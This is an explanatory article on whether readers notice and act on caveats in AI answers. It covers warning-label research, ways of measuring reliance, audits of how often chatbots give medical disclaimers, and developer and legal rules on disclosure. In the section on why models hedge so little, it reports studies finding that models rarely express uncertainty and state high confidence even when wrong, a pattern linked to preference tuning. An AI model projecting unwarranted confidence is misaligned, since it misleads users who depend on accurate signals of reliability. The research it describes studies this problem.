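# Do users notice caveats and warnings in AI answers?

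## What is a caveat, and what does it mean for a reader to register it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in large amounts of writing. Many of their answers are right, but the wrong ones often read just as smoothly. Developers therefore qualify these answers with a line at the foot of the screen, advice to see a professional, an "I'm not sure" or a percentage showing confidence. Whether these qualifications help depends on how readers respond to them. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades with product labels and safety signs, and researchers on automation and AI advice have developed ways to measure how far people follow a machine.

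### Four caveats on one answer

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot replies that a day or two of ibuprofen is fine for most people, adds "I'm not sure this holds if you have kidney trouble", and advises him to see a doctor. A label beside the answer reads "confidence: 70%", and small grey type at the bottom of the window reads "AI can make mistakes".

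All four are caveats. A caveat is any part of an AI answer, or of the screen around it, that warns the reader that the answer may be wrong, incomplete or unfit to act on. The grey footer is a general notice, which appears with every answer. The sentence about kidneys is a specific caveat, which marks particular answers or claims because they are more likely than others to be wrong. A specific caveat written in words inside the answer is a hedge. The confidence score is also a specific caveat if it matches the chance that the answer is right, which researchers call calibration. A score that is 70% for every answer is a general notice.

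The advice to consult a doctor is harder to classify. It is a specific caveat if the chatbot adds it only when an answer is shaky, but if the chatbot adds it to every health answer, it only marks the topic and gives no information about this particular answer. The man can't tell which it is from a single reply, because the wording is the same in both cases and he would have to compare many answers. For the same reason, "I'm not sure" is a general notice if it comes before every answer, however personal it sounds.

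Even a real hedge can express different kinds of uncertainty. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) separates outcome variability, model uncertainty and prompt ambiguity. A drive across Manhattan may take 20 minutes or 45, even when the distance and usual traffic are known. A model with training data that end in 2023 lacks facts about a 2024 car. A question about fuel economy has two answers if the driver does not say whether he means city or highway. The kidney hedge mostly reflects prompt ambiguity, since the man never mentioned his kidneys, and his best response is to supply the missing fact. Looking the answer up makes more sense when the model lacks knowledge. If the answer says only "I'm not sure", he can't tell which kind of uncertainty he faces.

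Caveats also differ in how easily a reader can skip them. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, the computer-security researcher Cranor places warnings on a scale from passive to active. Her example near the active end is the Firefox browser, which blocks a suspected phishing page until the user clicks past the warning. Every caveat on the ibuprofen answer is near the passive end.

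### From the screen to a decision

The best account of what has to happen next comes from research on physical warnings. Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues developed it as the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a source sending a warning through a channel to a receiver, whose response depends on attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) describes a later version that separates catching someone's attention from holding it. That version also accounts for the surroundings, such as poor lighting or other text on the label.

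In the ibuprofen case, the chatbot's developer is the source and the chat window is the channel. The caveat has to be delivered to the man, and if his phone reads the answer aloud, he never hears the grey footer. He has to notice the caveat and keep reading to the end of the sentence. He has to understand it, and he may well take "confidence: 70%" to mean that ibuprofen is safe for 70% of people. He has to believe that it applies to him and is not legal boilerplate. He has to care enough to bother, with a sore back and the pharmacy about to close. He does something different, such as ringing the pharmacist, only if all of this happens.

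Conzola and Wogalter (2001) point out in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that processing can stop at any of these stages. As an invented example, suppose 100 people see a screen with a caveat on it, and 80% of those who reach each step get through it: noticing, reading, understanding, believing and acting. Only about 33 of the 100 end up acting on the caveat, although no single step looks bad. If only 10 people notice the caveat, at most 10 can act on it, even if the wording, credibility and motivation are perfect.

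Designers easily miss failures at the early steps because the software has worked correctly. Cranor's example is the lock icon that browsers used to mark an encrypted connection. The icon appeared correctly, yet some users in interview studies had never noticed it, and an eye-tracking study found that most people did not try to look for it.

The chain is a simplification. Cranor warns against treating it as strictly linear, since people skip and repeat steps. Wogalter and colleagues note that a familiar warning can remind people of a hazard without getting their full conscious attention. A reader who already knows that chatbots make things up may doubt an answer without looking at the footer. The chain is useful for locating where a caveat fails. For example, if people read a caveat but misunderstand it, making the type bigger won't fix the problem.

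Each stage also has its own tests. Researchers can watch where passers-by look, or give people a surprise quiz on what they remember after one exposure. They can also ask people what a symbol means. The American standard for safety symbols requires that 85% of the public understand a symbol, and the international standard requires 67%. Wogalter and colleagues consider compliance in real surroundings the ideal test, but it is often too expensive or risky to run, and many studies instead measure what people say they would do. So a finding that a caveat "works" may mean only that people remembered it or rated it as clear.

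To register a caveat is to notice it, understand it and let it affect one's judgement of the answer. A reader can do all this without acting on the caveat. The man may take the caveat about kidneys seriously and trust the answer a little less, but still sensibly swallow the tablet because a recent blood test showed healthy kidneys.

Unlike a product warning, a caveat on an AI answer has no single correct response. Everyone who uses a solvent with a glove warning is meant to wear gloves, and the more people who do, the better. But an AI answer with a caveat may be perfectly good. A reader who discards every such answer has, in a sense, complied, but has also lost a lot of correct information.

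### Doubt, checking and reliance

A reader can do several things between reading a caveat and making a decision, and studies often treat them as one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates doubt, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance. Doubt is recognizing that the answer may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and it succeeds only if it finds the error when there is one. Reliance is letting the AI's answer decide one's own answer or action.

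A reader's doubt, checking and reliance don't always change together. The man may doubt the answer but still take the ibuprofen because checking is a nuisance. He may search the web, find a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake, and become more confident in the answer. Or he may decide against the ibuprofen without checking anything, so he no longer relies on the answer but still doesn't know whether it was right. An experimenter who records only his final choice cannot tell which of these happened.

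Trust also differs from these responses because it is an attitude rather than an act, and questionnaires about it predict behaviour unevenly. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which what people said about a decision aid differed from how they used it. A caveat may therefore lower trust ratings without changing decisions.

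### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments borrow a design from research on human advice called the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them had participants answer in steps like this.

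The first answer matters because agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance. If the man already thought ibuprofen was fine and the chatbot agrees, he will "follow" the advice without relying on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to plain agreement rates. A common alternative is the switch fraction, which is the share of cases in which the participant switched to the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer differed from it.

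Even the switch fraction doesn't show whether switching was a good idea. To measure that, researchers have to count right and wrong advice separately. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI answers, underreliance is rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance is accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. But studies differ in how they score some cases. If a participant starts out wrong, sees wrong advice and ends up wrong, the traditional scoring that Raees and Papangelis describe counts this as overreliance. A newer scoring, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the case out because the advice may have changed nothing. It counts only how often people switched when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Two papers can therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical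 behaviour.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Say the man guesses that ibuprofen takes 20 minutes to work, the chatbot gives 60, and he settles on 30. He has moved 10 minutes out of a possible 40, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it completely. If his first guess had been 60, the weight would be undefined, because his guess would already have matched the advice.

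Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. The unflattering description reduced the shift by only five points compared with the neutral one, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce reliance by warning people about the adviser. The advice in such studies may come from other people or from an algorithm, so the percentages apply only loosely to chatbots.

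Averages can also mislead. Love and colleagues point out that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the rest. The first person partly discounts all advice, while the second decides each time whether to accept it, and a good caveat might influence that decision. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange in a display and then saw a machine's recommendation. A simple averaging rule fitted the participants' behaviour best, though some individuals did something else.

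These methods don't perfectly match how people use chatbots. People seldom write down their own answer before they ask, and doing so may make participants think harder than they normally would. Ibrahim and colleagues add that real use runs over many turns, that a reader may accept one claim in an answer and reject the next, and that personal advice often has no correct answer to score against. They suggest also recording behaviour such as clicks on sources and follow-up questions. Experiments with clear right and wrong answers remain the best evidence on whether a caveat improves decisions, but they cover only the simpler part of what people do with chatbots.

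### One hundred answers, twenty of them wrong

How much could a caveat help a reader who registered it perfectly? Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. A general notice appears on all 100, while a specific caveat appears on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific caveat | 15 | 10 | 25 |
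| No specific caveat | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio measures how well a caveat separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance of seeing the caveat on a wrong answer divided by the chance of seeing it on a right one. The general notice appears on every answer, so its ratio is 1. The specific caveat appears on 75% of wrong answers (15 of 20) and 12.5% of right ones (10 of 80), so its ratio is 6.

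Multiplying the odds of error by this ratio gives the new odds. Before any caveat, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The general notice doesn't change them, so each answer still has a 20% chance of being wrong. A reader who thought chatbots never made mistakes may learn from the notice that they do, but it can't help him tell which answers are wrong. The specific caveat raises the odds to 1.5, a 60% chance of error, which matches the 15 wrong answers out of 25 in the table. Its absence is also informative, since only 5 of the 75 answers without it, about 7%, are wrong.

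The difference matters when the reader has limited time. If he can check 25 answers and catches every error in the ones he checks, he finds 15 errors by choosing answers with the specific caveat. With only the general notice, he has to choose at random, so he finds an average of 5 errors in 25 answers and would have to check 75 to average 15.

He might instead check nothing and reject 25 answers. A good decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so accepting everything gives 80 good decisions. If the general notice makes him reject a random quarter of the answers, he rejects 5 wrong ones and 20 right ones, and makes only 65 good decisions. His overreliance has still fallen from 100% to 75%, so a study that measured only overreliance would report a success. If he rejects the 25 answers with the specific caveat, he makes 85 good decisions.

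That figure assumes that he registers every caveat and acts on it. If he does so for only a third of them, as in the five-step chain with 80% passing each step, he rejects about 5 of the 15 wrong answers and about 3 of the 10 right ones. He then makes roughly 82 good decisions, two more than he would with no caveats.

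## How often do AI systems give caveats, and where do they put them?

The chatbot in that example attached a specific caveat to a quarter of its answers. For real chatbots, the share depends mostly on what counts as a caveat. Two research teams put health questions to leading models within a few months of each other in 2025. One counted only statements that the model is not a doctor, and found them in fewer than 1% of the newest models' answers. The other also counted advice to see a doctor, and found at least one of the two in nearly all answers.

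### Statements that the model is not a doctor

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines. There were 100 questions each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results, and each model answered every question three times. The single 2022 model gave a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

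A sentence counted as a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count because it doesn't mention the model's limits. That choice is defensible, but a model could refer every user to a doctor and still have a disclaimer rate of zero.

The decline is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the four falling averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and her colleagues ran all their tests between February and April 2025, so that figure shows how an old model behaved in 2025, not what people read in 2022. The 2024 figure is a plain average over nine models, one of which, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. The other eight average about 1.3%. By this measure, most models had almost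 stopped giving disclaimers by 2024, and the decline looks smooth in large part because of that one outlier.

Disclaimer rates varied as much by topic as by the age of the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. Even the 2022 model would almost never have given one to the man who asks about ibuprofen and lisinopril.

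The same researchers showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other two kinds of image. A plain average over the four models is roughly 10%, which is still lower than the 2023 figure.

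### Advice to see a professional

In a later audit, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of sentence separately. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, most of them about a psychiatric condition such as depression or bulimia, in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They added one of five questions, such as "What would you recommend for me?", and sent every combination three times to each of 41 models. Another language model then sorted the 35,055 answers.

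Of these answers, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% included a statement that the model was an AI, was not a doctor, or was not qualified to advise. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to questions written as a relative or patient, and in 66% of answers to those written as a clinician. Part of that gap may reflect the prompts, since the clinician's version always named the condition and the other two usually only described symptoms.

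Hardly any of the models were close to the 11% average. Twenty-one of the 41 gave the not-a-doctor statement in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave it in 91%. The table shows how often some of the newer models gave the statement when prompts were written in the patient's voice.

| Model | Advises seeing a professional | States that it is not a doctor |
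|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across developers or generations, although some product lines show the decline that Sharma and colleagues describe. For example, Google's Flash models fell from 31% in version 2.5 to 1% in version 3.7. Anthropic's Claude models were low throughout, so they could not have fallen much.

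The 85% is uncertain because human coders often disagreed about whether an answer advised seeing a professional. Pairs of coders checked 200 of the answers and agreed on only 77% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.39, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. They also flagged 74% of the answers as giving this advice, compared with the sorting model's 85%. It seems hard to tell whether a phrase like "sometimes doctors add a second drug" counts as advice to see a doctor. The coders agreed much more often on whether an answer included the not-a-doctor statement, with a chance-corrected score of 0.79.

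### Why the counts do not line up

The figures of 0.97% in 2025 and 11% in 2026 don't show a recovery, because the two audits aren't directly comparable. Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, while Sharma and colleagues averaged over five topics, including one where disclaimers were almost absent. Sharma's team searched for set phrases and then reviewed answers by hand, while Flathers's team used a language model to judge the answers.

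GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both audits, which gives a rough idea of how much such choices matter. On mental health questions, it gave disclaimers in 80.7% of answers in the first audit, compared with 12% of answers to patients and 24% of answers to relatives in the second. The two teams may have tested different versions of the model, but they were looking for much the same disclaimer in the same field. Measured rates can evidently differ by more than 50 points without any developer deciding to warn people less.

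Different definitions alone can change the measured rate even more. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors. They rated each answer on a five-step scale from no disclaimer, through a general one, to "seek medical attention immediately". Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms got worse. Grok 3 gave a plain or urgent referral in 89% of its answers. The same model scored 0% in the audit by Sharma and colleagues, but both results can be right because the studies used different definitions.

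Disclaimer rates vary widely for answers about medical images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, using a definition of "disclaimer" close to the strict one, and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues found them in no more than about 12% of the answers that 2024 versions of GPT-4o gave about mammograms. On back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but in only 28% of answers that involved images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included disclaimers in all their answers to text questions and in none that involved images. The study had only 50 answers involving images, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but any drop is worrying because models often read medical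 images badly.

The big audits also leave out part of what a user sees. Sharma, Flathers and Reis all reached the models through an API, which lets one program send text to a model and receive text back. Most people use an app instead. The app may give the model hidden instructions before the user's question, and these can make caveats more or less common. It also shows a grey line at the bottom of the window that says "AI can make mistakes". An audit through the API doesn't capture that line, so it can record no caveat for an answer that every app user would see with one.

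### Whether these caveats mark the doubtful answers

Frequent caveats would be a good sign if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. Most of the health audits did not test this, but they give some hints.

Models adjust their advice to how serious the case looks. Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist sort the 227 questions by urgency, and all four models gave stronger referrals for the more urgent ones. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on images with worrying findings than on normal ones. But a more serious case is not necessarily a more uncertain one, since a model can correctly say that crushing chest pain needs an ambulance and still be wrong about a rash.

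The models also usually recommended seeing a doctor when a case was mild. In the study by Reis and colleagues, four models each answered 77 questions about problems that suited self-care or could wait, giving 308 answers. Only 30 of all 908 answers in the study contained no referral. Even if all 30 were for mild cases, at least 90% of the answers to mild cases would still have included advice to see a doctor, either now or if the problem got worse. This advice may often be sensible, but it is too common to help readers identify the doubtful answers.

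*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and compared how often the answers to each were potentially harmful with how often they carried a disclaimer. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear relation between the two. Ten cases are too few to establish much, but the result is consistent with the other evidence that these caveats are more like general notices on health topics than warnings about particular answers.

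Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers became rarer as diagnostic accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.64 on medical images. Newer models were more accurate and gave disclaimers less often. The correlation compares whole models with each other, so it can't show whether any model warned more often on the images it got wrong.

### Notices around the answer

The general notices at the edge of the screen vary far less. *AI Disclaimers* (2024), a personal blog post, recorded their wording in June of that year. ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's asked users to double-check its responses, and Gemini's mentioned possible errors about people in particular. The search engine Perplexity showed no notice. Later examples are similar. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of advice for designers, describes Gemini's notice as a statement that it can make mistakes,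 with encouragement to double-check. Microsoft presents this as good practice, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises companies to test them on real users.

Some early products gave caveats more space on the screen. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) contrasts the first ChatGPT start screen, which had a prominent section headed "Limitations", with Grok's single line, "Grok can make mistakes."

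The notice usually appears under the box where the user types. *AI patterns library*, a collection of interface examples from the software firm TechMagic, shows Microsoft Copilot's there. The travel site Booking puts its notice at the top of the chat, where it scrolls out of sight after one or two replies. Claude and Notion AI place theirs directly under the answer, beside the copy buttons, and TechMagic writes that the user "will definitely notice it while copying". This is a designer's hunch that only an experiment on placement could confirm.

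Google reminds teenagers more often than adults that AI answers can be wrong, according to *Google Search*, Common Sense Media's assessment of Google's AI features, which ran from May to July 2026.

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, and many people read them without having asked for an AI answer. In February 2026 the Guardian reported that medical summaries showed no disclaimer when they first appeared, in an article that the Irish Examiner ran as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Readers had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text to find a notice, in smaller and lighter type, that the summary was for information only, that they should consult a professional for medical advice, and that AI responses may include mistakes.

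Google did not dispute the placement or the type. Its spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that the summaries don't encourage people to seek medical advice, since they frequently do so in the text itself "when appropriate". As with the audits, the two sides were looking at different kinds of caveat. The Guardian was looking for a notice about AI error, and Google pointed to referrals. A reader who is told at the end of a summary to "see a doctor if the pain lasts" has not been warned that the rest of the summary may be false.

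Sonali Sharma, who led the disclaimer audit, also said in the article that a summary that looks complete reassures people and discourages them from scrolling or clicking further. If she is right, the readers most easily satisfied by the summary are the least likely to reach the notice that follows it. Google has since removed AI Overviews from some, but not all, medical searches.

### Why models hedge so little

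Referrals are common in health answers and footers are common everywhere. Hedges, phrases that mark a particular claim as uncertain, are much rarer, partly because of how developers train models.

After training a model to predict text, its developer usually tunes it on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to mark down "I'm not sure", the chatbot will learn to leave it out, even when it is justified.

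Zhou, Hwang and colleagues reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that the models they tested seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were incorrect. They also examined the preference data that developers use for tuning and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models, which gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer.

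Those models are long out of date, but the pattern has persisted in later tests. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several of them. Ulmer and colleagues found in 2025 that models favored decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, so they hedged little. Jackson and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want. Numerical confidence ratings are no more reliable than verbal hedges. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

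Models don't have to hedge so rarely. Eikema and colleagues showed in 2025 that extra training could bring a model's hedges closer to its actual uncertainty. Preference tuning can't fully explain the lack of hedging, since nearly every model still tells users to "see your doctor" after it. Perhaps raters mind a referral less than a hedge because the answer itself still sounds sure. Benchmarks that reward guessing also discourage hedging, as raters do.

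Developers also deliberately discourage some caveats. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". They count needless warnings and disclaimers among the faults of an over-cautious answer, though they also want Claude to admit uncertainty where it matters. They fear that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, Claude would draw a broader lesson about itself: "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs. The habit could then spread to unrelated behaviour. This argument rests on their current understanding of how models generalize, which may be wrong.

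OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's rule of thumb was that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. OpenAI also asked for more caution where a wrong answer could do serious harm, and wanted disclaimers on medical, legal and financial questions to be short and to recommend a professional when appropriate. By the rule of thumb, the kidney hedge belongs in the ibuprofen answer because a man with bad kidneys ought to act differently, but a reminder that the chatbot is an AI probably doesn't belong there.

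The rules are fairly consistent with the audits. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Claude is trained to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. In the tests by Flathers and colleagues, each Claude model said it was not a doctor in at most 5% of its answers in each of the three voices, but sent patients to a professional in at least 86% of its answers. If Claude acknowledges its limits, it does so mostly by referring people to professionals.

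Users' preferences give companies another reason to cut back on caveats. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. The researchers worked at Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that makes public-service advertising. Seventy percent of respondents already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When asked to highlight phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices, people gave "AI can make mistakes" about 1.5 favourable marks for every unfavourable one, compared with four for "Verify the results". Kelley and colleagues advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear advice on checking, though they add that new users may need more reminders. Their survey measured what people like to read, which may differ from what works.

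The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies may also be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use as they compete for customers. That is plausible, but he was commenting from outside the companies. Sharma and colleagues could not say which design changes caused the decline they measured, because the companies do not publish how they control such messages.

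### What the law requires on the screen

Lawmakers have mostly required disclosure that a system is AI, rather than caveats about its answers. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious from the circumstances. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Other parts of the article cover marking AI-generated content and disclosing deepfakes.

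California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like a continuing social relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must repeat this reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours of continuous use. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This disclosure is closer to a caveat in the sense used here, though it is a general notice about the product.

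Neither of these disclosure duties requires a company to tell a reader that a particular answer is doubtful. Learning that they are talking to a machine can matter a lot to someone who thought it was a nurse, but the man with the sore back opened a chatbot on purpose, so he would learn nothing new from the line "You are chatting with an AI."

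## What does research on warning labels and alerts say about being noticed?

California's requirement for a "clear and conspicuous" notice reflects an old idea in product safety, that more people will heed a warning if it is easier to see. Researchers have tested this idea for about forty years with warnings on drain cleaner and cigarette packets, at racquetball courts and in web browsers. More people do notice a conspicuous warning, but whether they heed it depends heavily on how much effort that takes and how often they have seen the warning before.

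### How much a better label helps

Cox and colleagues pooled 15 studies in 1997 and found that product labels made people behave more safely overall, although the results varied widely. Argo and Main analyzed 72 effects from 39 papers in 2004. Purmehdi and three colleagues did the largest of these analyses, which appears in his *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016). It covers 243 effects from 66 papers published between 1983 and 2014, with 33,243 participants.

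Purmehdi expresses each effect as a correlation, where 0 means the warning made no difference and 1 means it completely determined the outcome. Having a label rather than none had an average effect of 0.24. If half of all people respond as intended, this means, roughly, that about 62% of people with a label do so, compared with 38% of people without one. But Purmehdi's plausible range for any single study is −0.20 to 0.68, so a particular label could easily do nothing or make things slightly worse.

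The effects also depend on what the label asks people to do. Purmehdi separated labels that ask people to stop or cut down, such as those on cigarettes and alcohol, from labels that explain how to use a product safely. The two kinds had similar effects on attention (0.32 for stop-or-cut-down labels and 0.35 for safe-use labels) and on recall (0.31 and 0.32). Tests of attention and recall alone would have missed the difference in behaviour, where the effects were 0.18 for stop-or-cut-down labels and 0.39 for safe-use labels. By the same rough guide, those effects correspond to 59% against 41% and 70% against 30%.

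Purmehdi suggests that people follow safe-use labels more because the danger is immediate and they can take the precaution and keep using the product. Someone who splashes solvent in his eyes knows it at once, and he can still finish the job wearing goggles. A smoker has to give up cigarettes to avoid a cancer he may never get. A caveat on an AI answer is like a safe-use label in that the reader can check the answer and still use the chatbot, but it is like a cigarette warning in that he may not discover the harm from a wrong answer for years, if ever.

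Purmehdi also compared labels that differed in design. The figures below combine every outcome from attention to behaviour and group some design features together, so they don't isolate the effect of larger type on recall.

| Feature that varied | Average effect | Confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, including signal words and explicit instructions | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 27 |
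| Text format, including type size and colour | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.31 | 28 |
| Shape, border and colour of the label | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 19 |
| Position on the product | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.55 | 9 |
| Picture meant to frighten | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 53 |
| Picture not meant to frighten | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.16 | 18 |

Position has the highest average, but that average rests on only nine effects and its interval overlaps with all the others. The table is stronger evidence that design has some effect than that any one feature works better than another. The weak result for ordinary pictures is surprising because Wogalter and colleagues cite several studies in which symbols made a warning more likely to attract attention. The two findings can both be true if people look at a symbol but don't change what they do.

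A study's method influences the measured effect of a warning about as much as the label's design does. Experiments that compared a warning with no warning found an average effect of 0.32, while surveys found 0.14. Purmehdi therefore advises policymakers not to conclude that a new warning has failed just because a survey shows a smaller effect than earlier experiments did.

### Noticed by 98%, followed by 17%

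The review by Wogalter and colleagues reports that people noticed red warnings more than black ones, and that passers-by looked more often at signs with thick coloured borders. People took DANGER to mean the greatest hazard and NOTICE the least, but did not clearly distinguish WARNING from CAUTION. Studies in the review have also linked explicit statements, such as "Severe lung injury can result", with a stronger sense of danger and more use of protective equipment than general ones, such as "You could be injured".

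In much of this research, people look at a sign and rate how dangerous the hazard seems or how likely they would be to comply. In *Safety Signs & Labels*, the safety consultants Young, Frantz and colleagues (2002) looked for studies that had observed what people did. They compared plain warnings with ones in the style of the American national standard, which have a signal word, a coloured panel and often a symbol.

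The studies found no evidence that the standard style of warning sign increased compliance. Among 420 racquetball players, 10% wore protective glasses whether the sign was plain black text or followed the standard. In another study, researchers put up scaffolding in front of three doors and watched 4,620 people approach the building. A sign asking them to use the centre door made more people avoid the hazard, but the plain sign worked as well as the colourful one. There were few such studies, and nobody had designed them to test the standard itself. But the standard-style signs usually had stronger content too, so if anything the comparison favoured them.

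One of the studies shows why ratings can mislead. Thirty-seven people mixed what they believed were chemicals, with gloves and goggles on the table and a sign on the wall above. None of them looked at the sign before starting. But when they later rated how likely they would be to wear the equipment if they saw such a sign, the average was 88 out of 100 for the standard style and 69 for plain text.

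A warning may have little effect even when almost everyone notices it. In an experiment with 84 people setting up an office, the researchers stuck a label across a filing cabinet so that neither drawer would open until the person removed it. The label told them to load the bottom drawer first. Wogalter and colleagues cite this experiment in favour of putting warnings on the object itself, because 98% of participants noticed the label. Young and colleagues add that only 57% read any of the label, nobody reported reading all of it, and 14 people (17%) loaded the bottom drawer first. Ten of those 14 had not read any of the label, so at most four of the 84 people could have been following it.

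In an earlier cabinet experiment with a plain label, compliance was as high as 53%, and 40% of those who saw the label read all of it. The tasks differed, so the compliance can't be credited entirely to the plain label. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that the signal word and the orange panel had much effect.

### Moving the warning into the instructions

Frantz, one of the consultants, had tried a different approach as a doctoral student at the University of Michigan. He suspected that people read labels to get a job done and skip whatever doesn't help. If so, a bright warning box helps them see which part to skip.

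Pobojewski's *Product warning labels* describes an experiment by Frantz, who told 80 undergraduates that he was studying the effect of background music on household tasks. They had to unclog a sink with a drain cleaner and coat a plant stand with a wood sealant while a hidden camera recorded them. Both products were mock-ups, and each had four versions of the label. One version followed the real product's label, with the warnings in a separate section. The others varied where the safety information appeared, how explicit it was, and whether the text was a paragraph or a numbered list.

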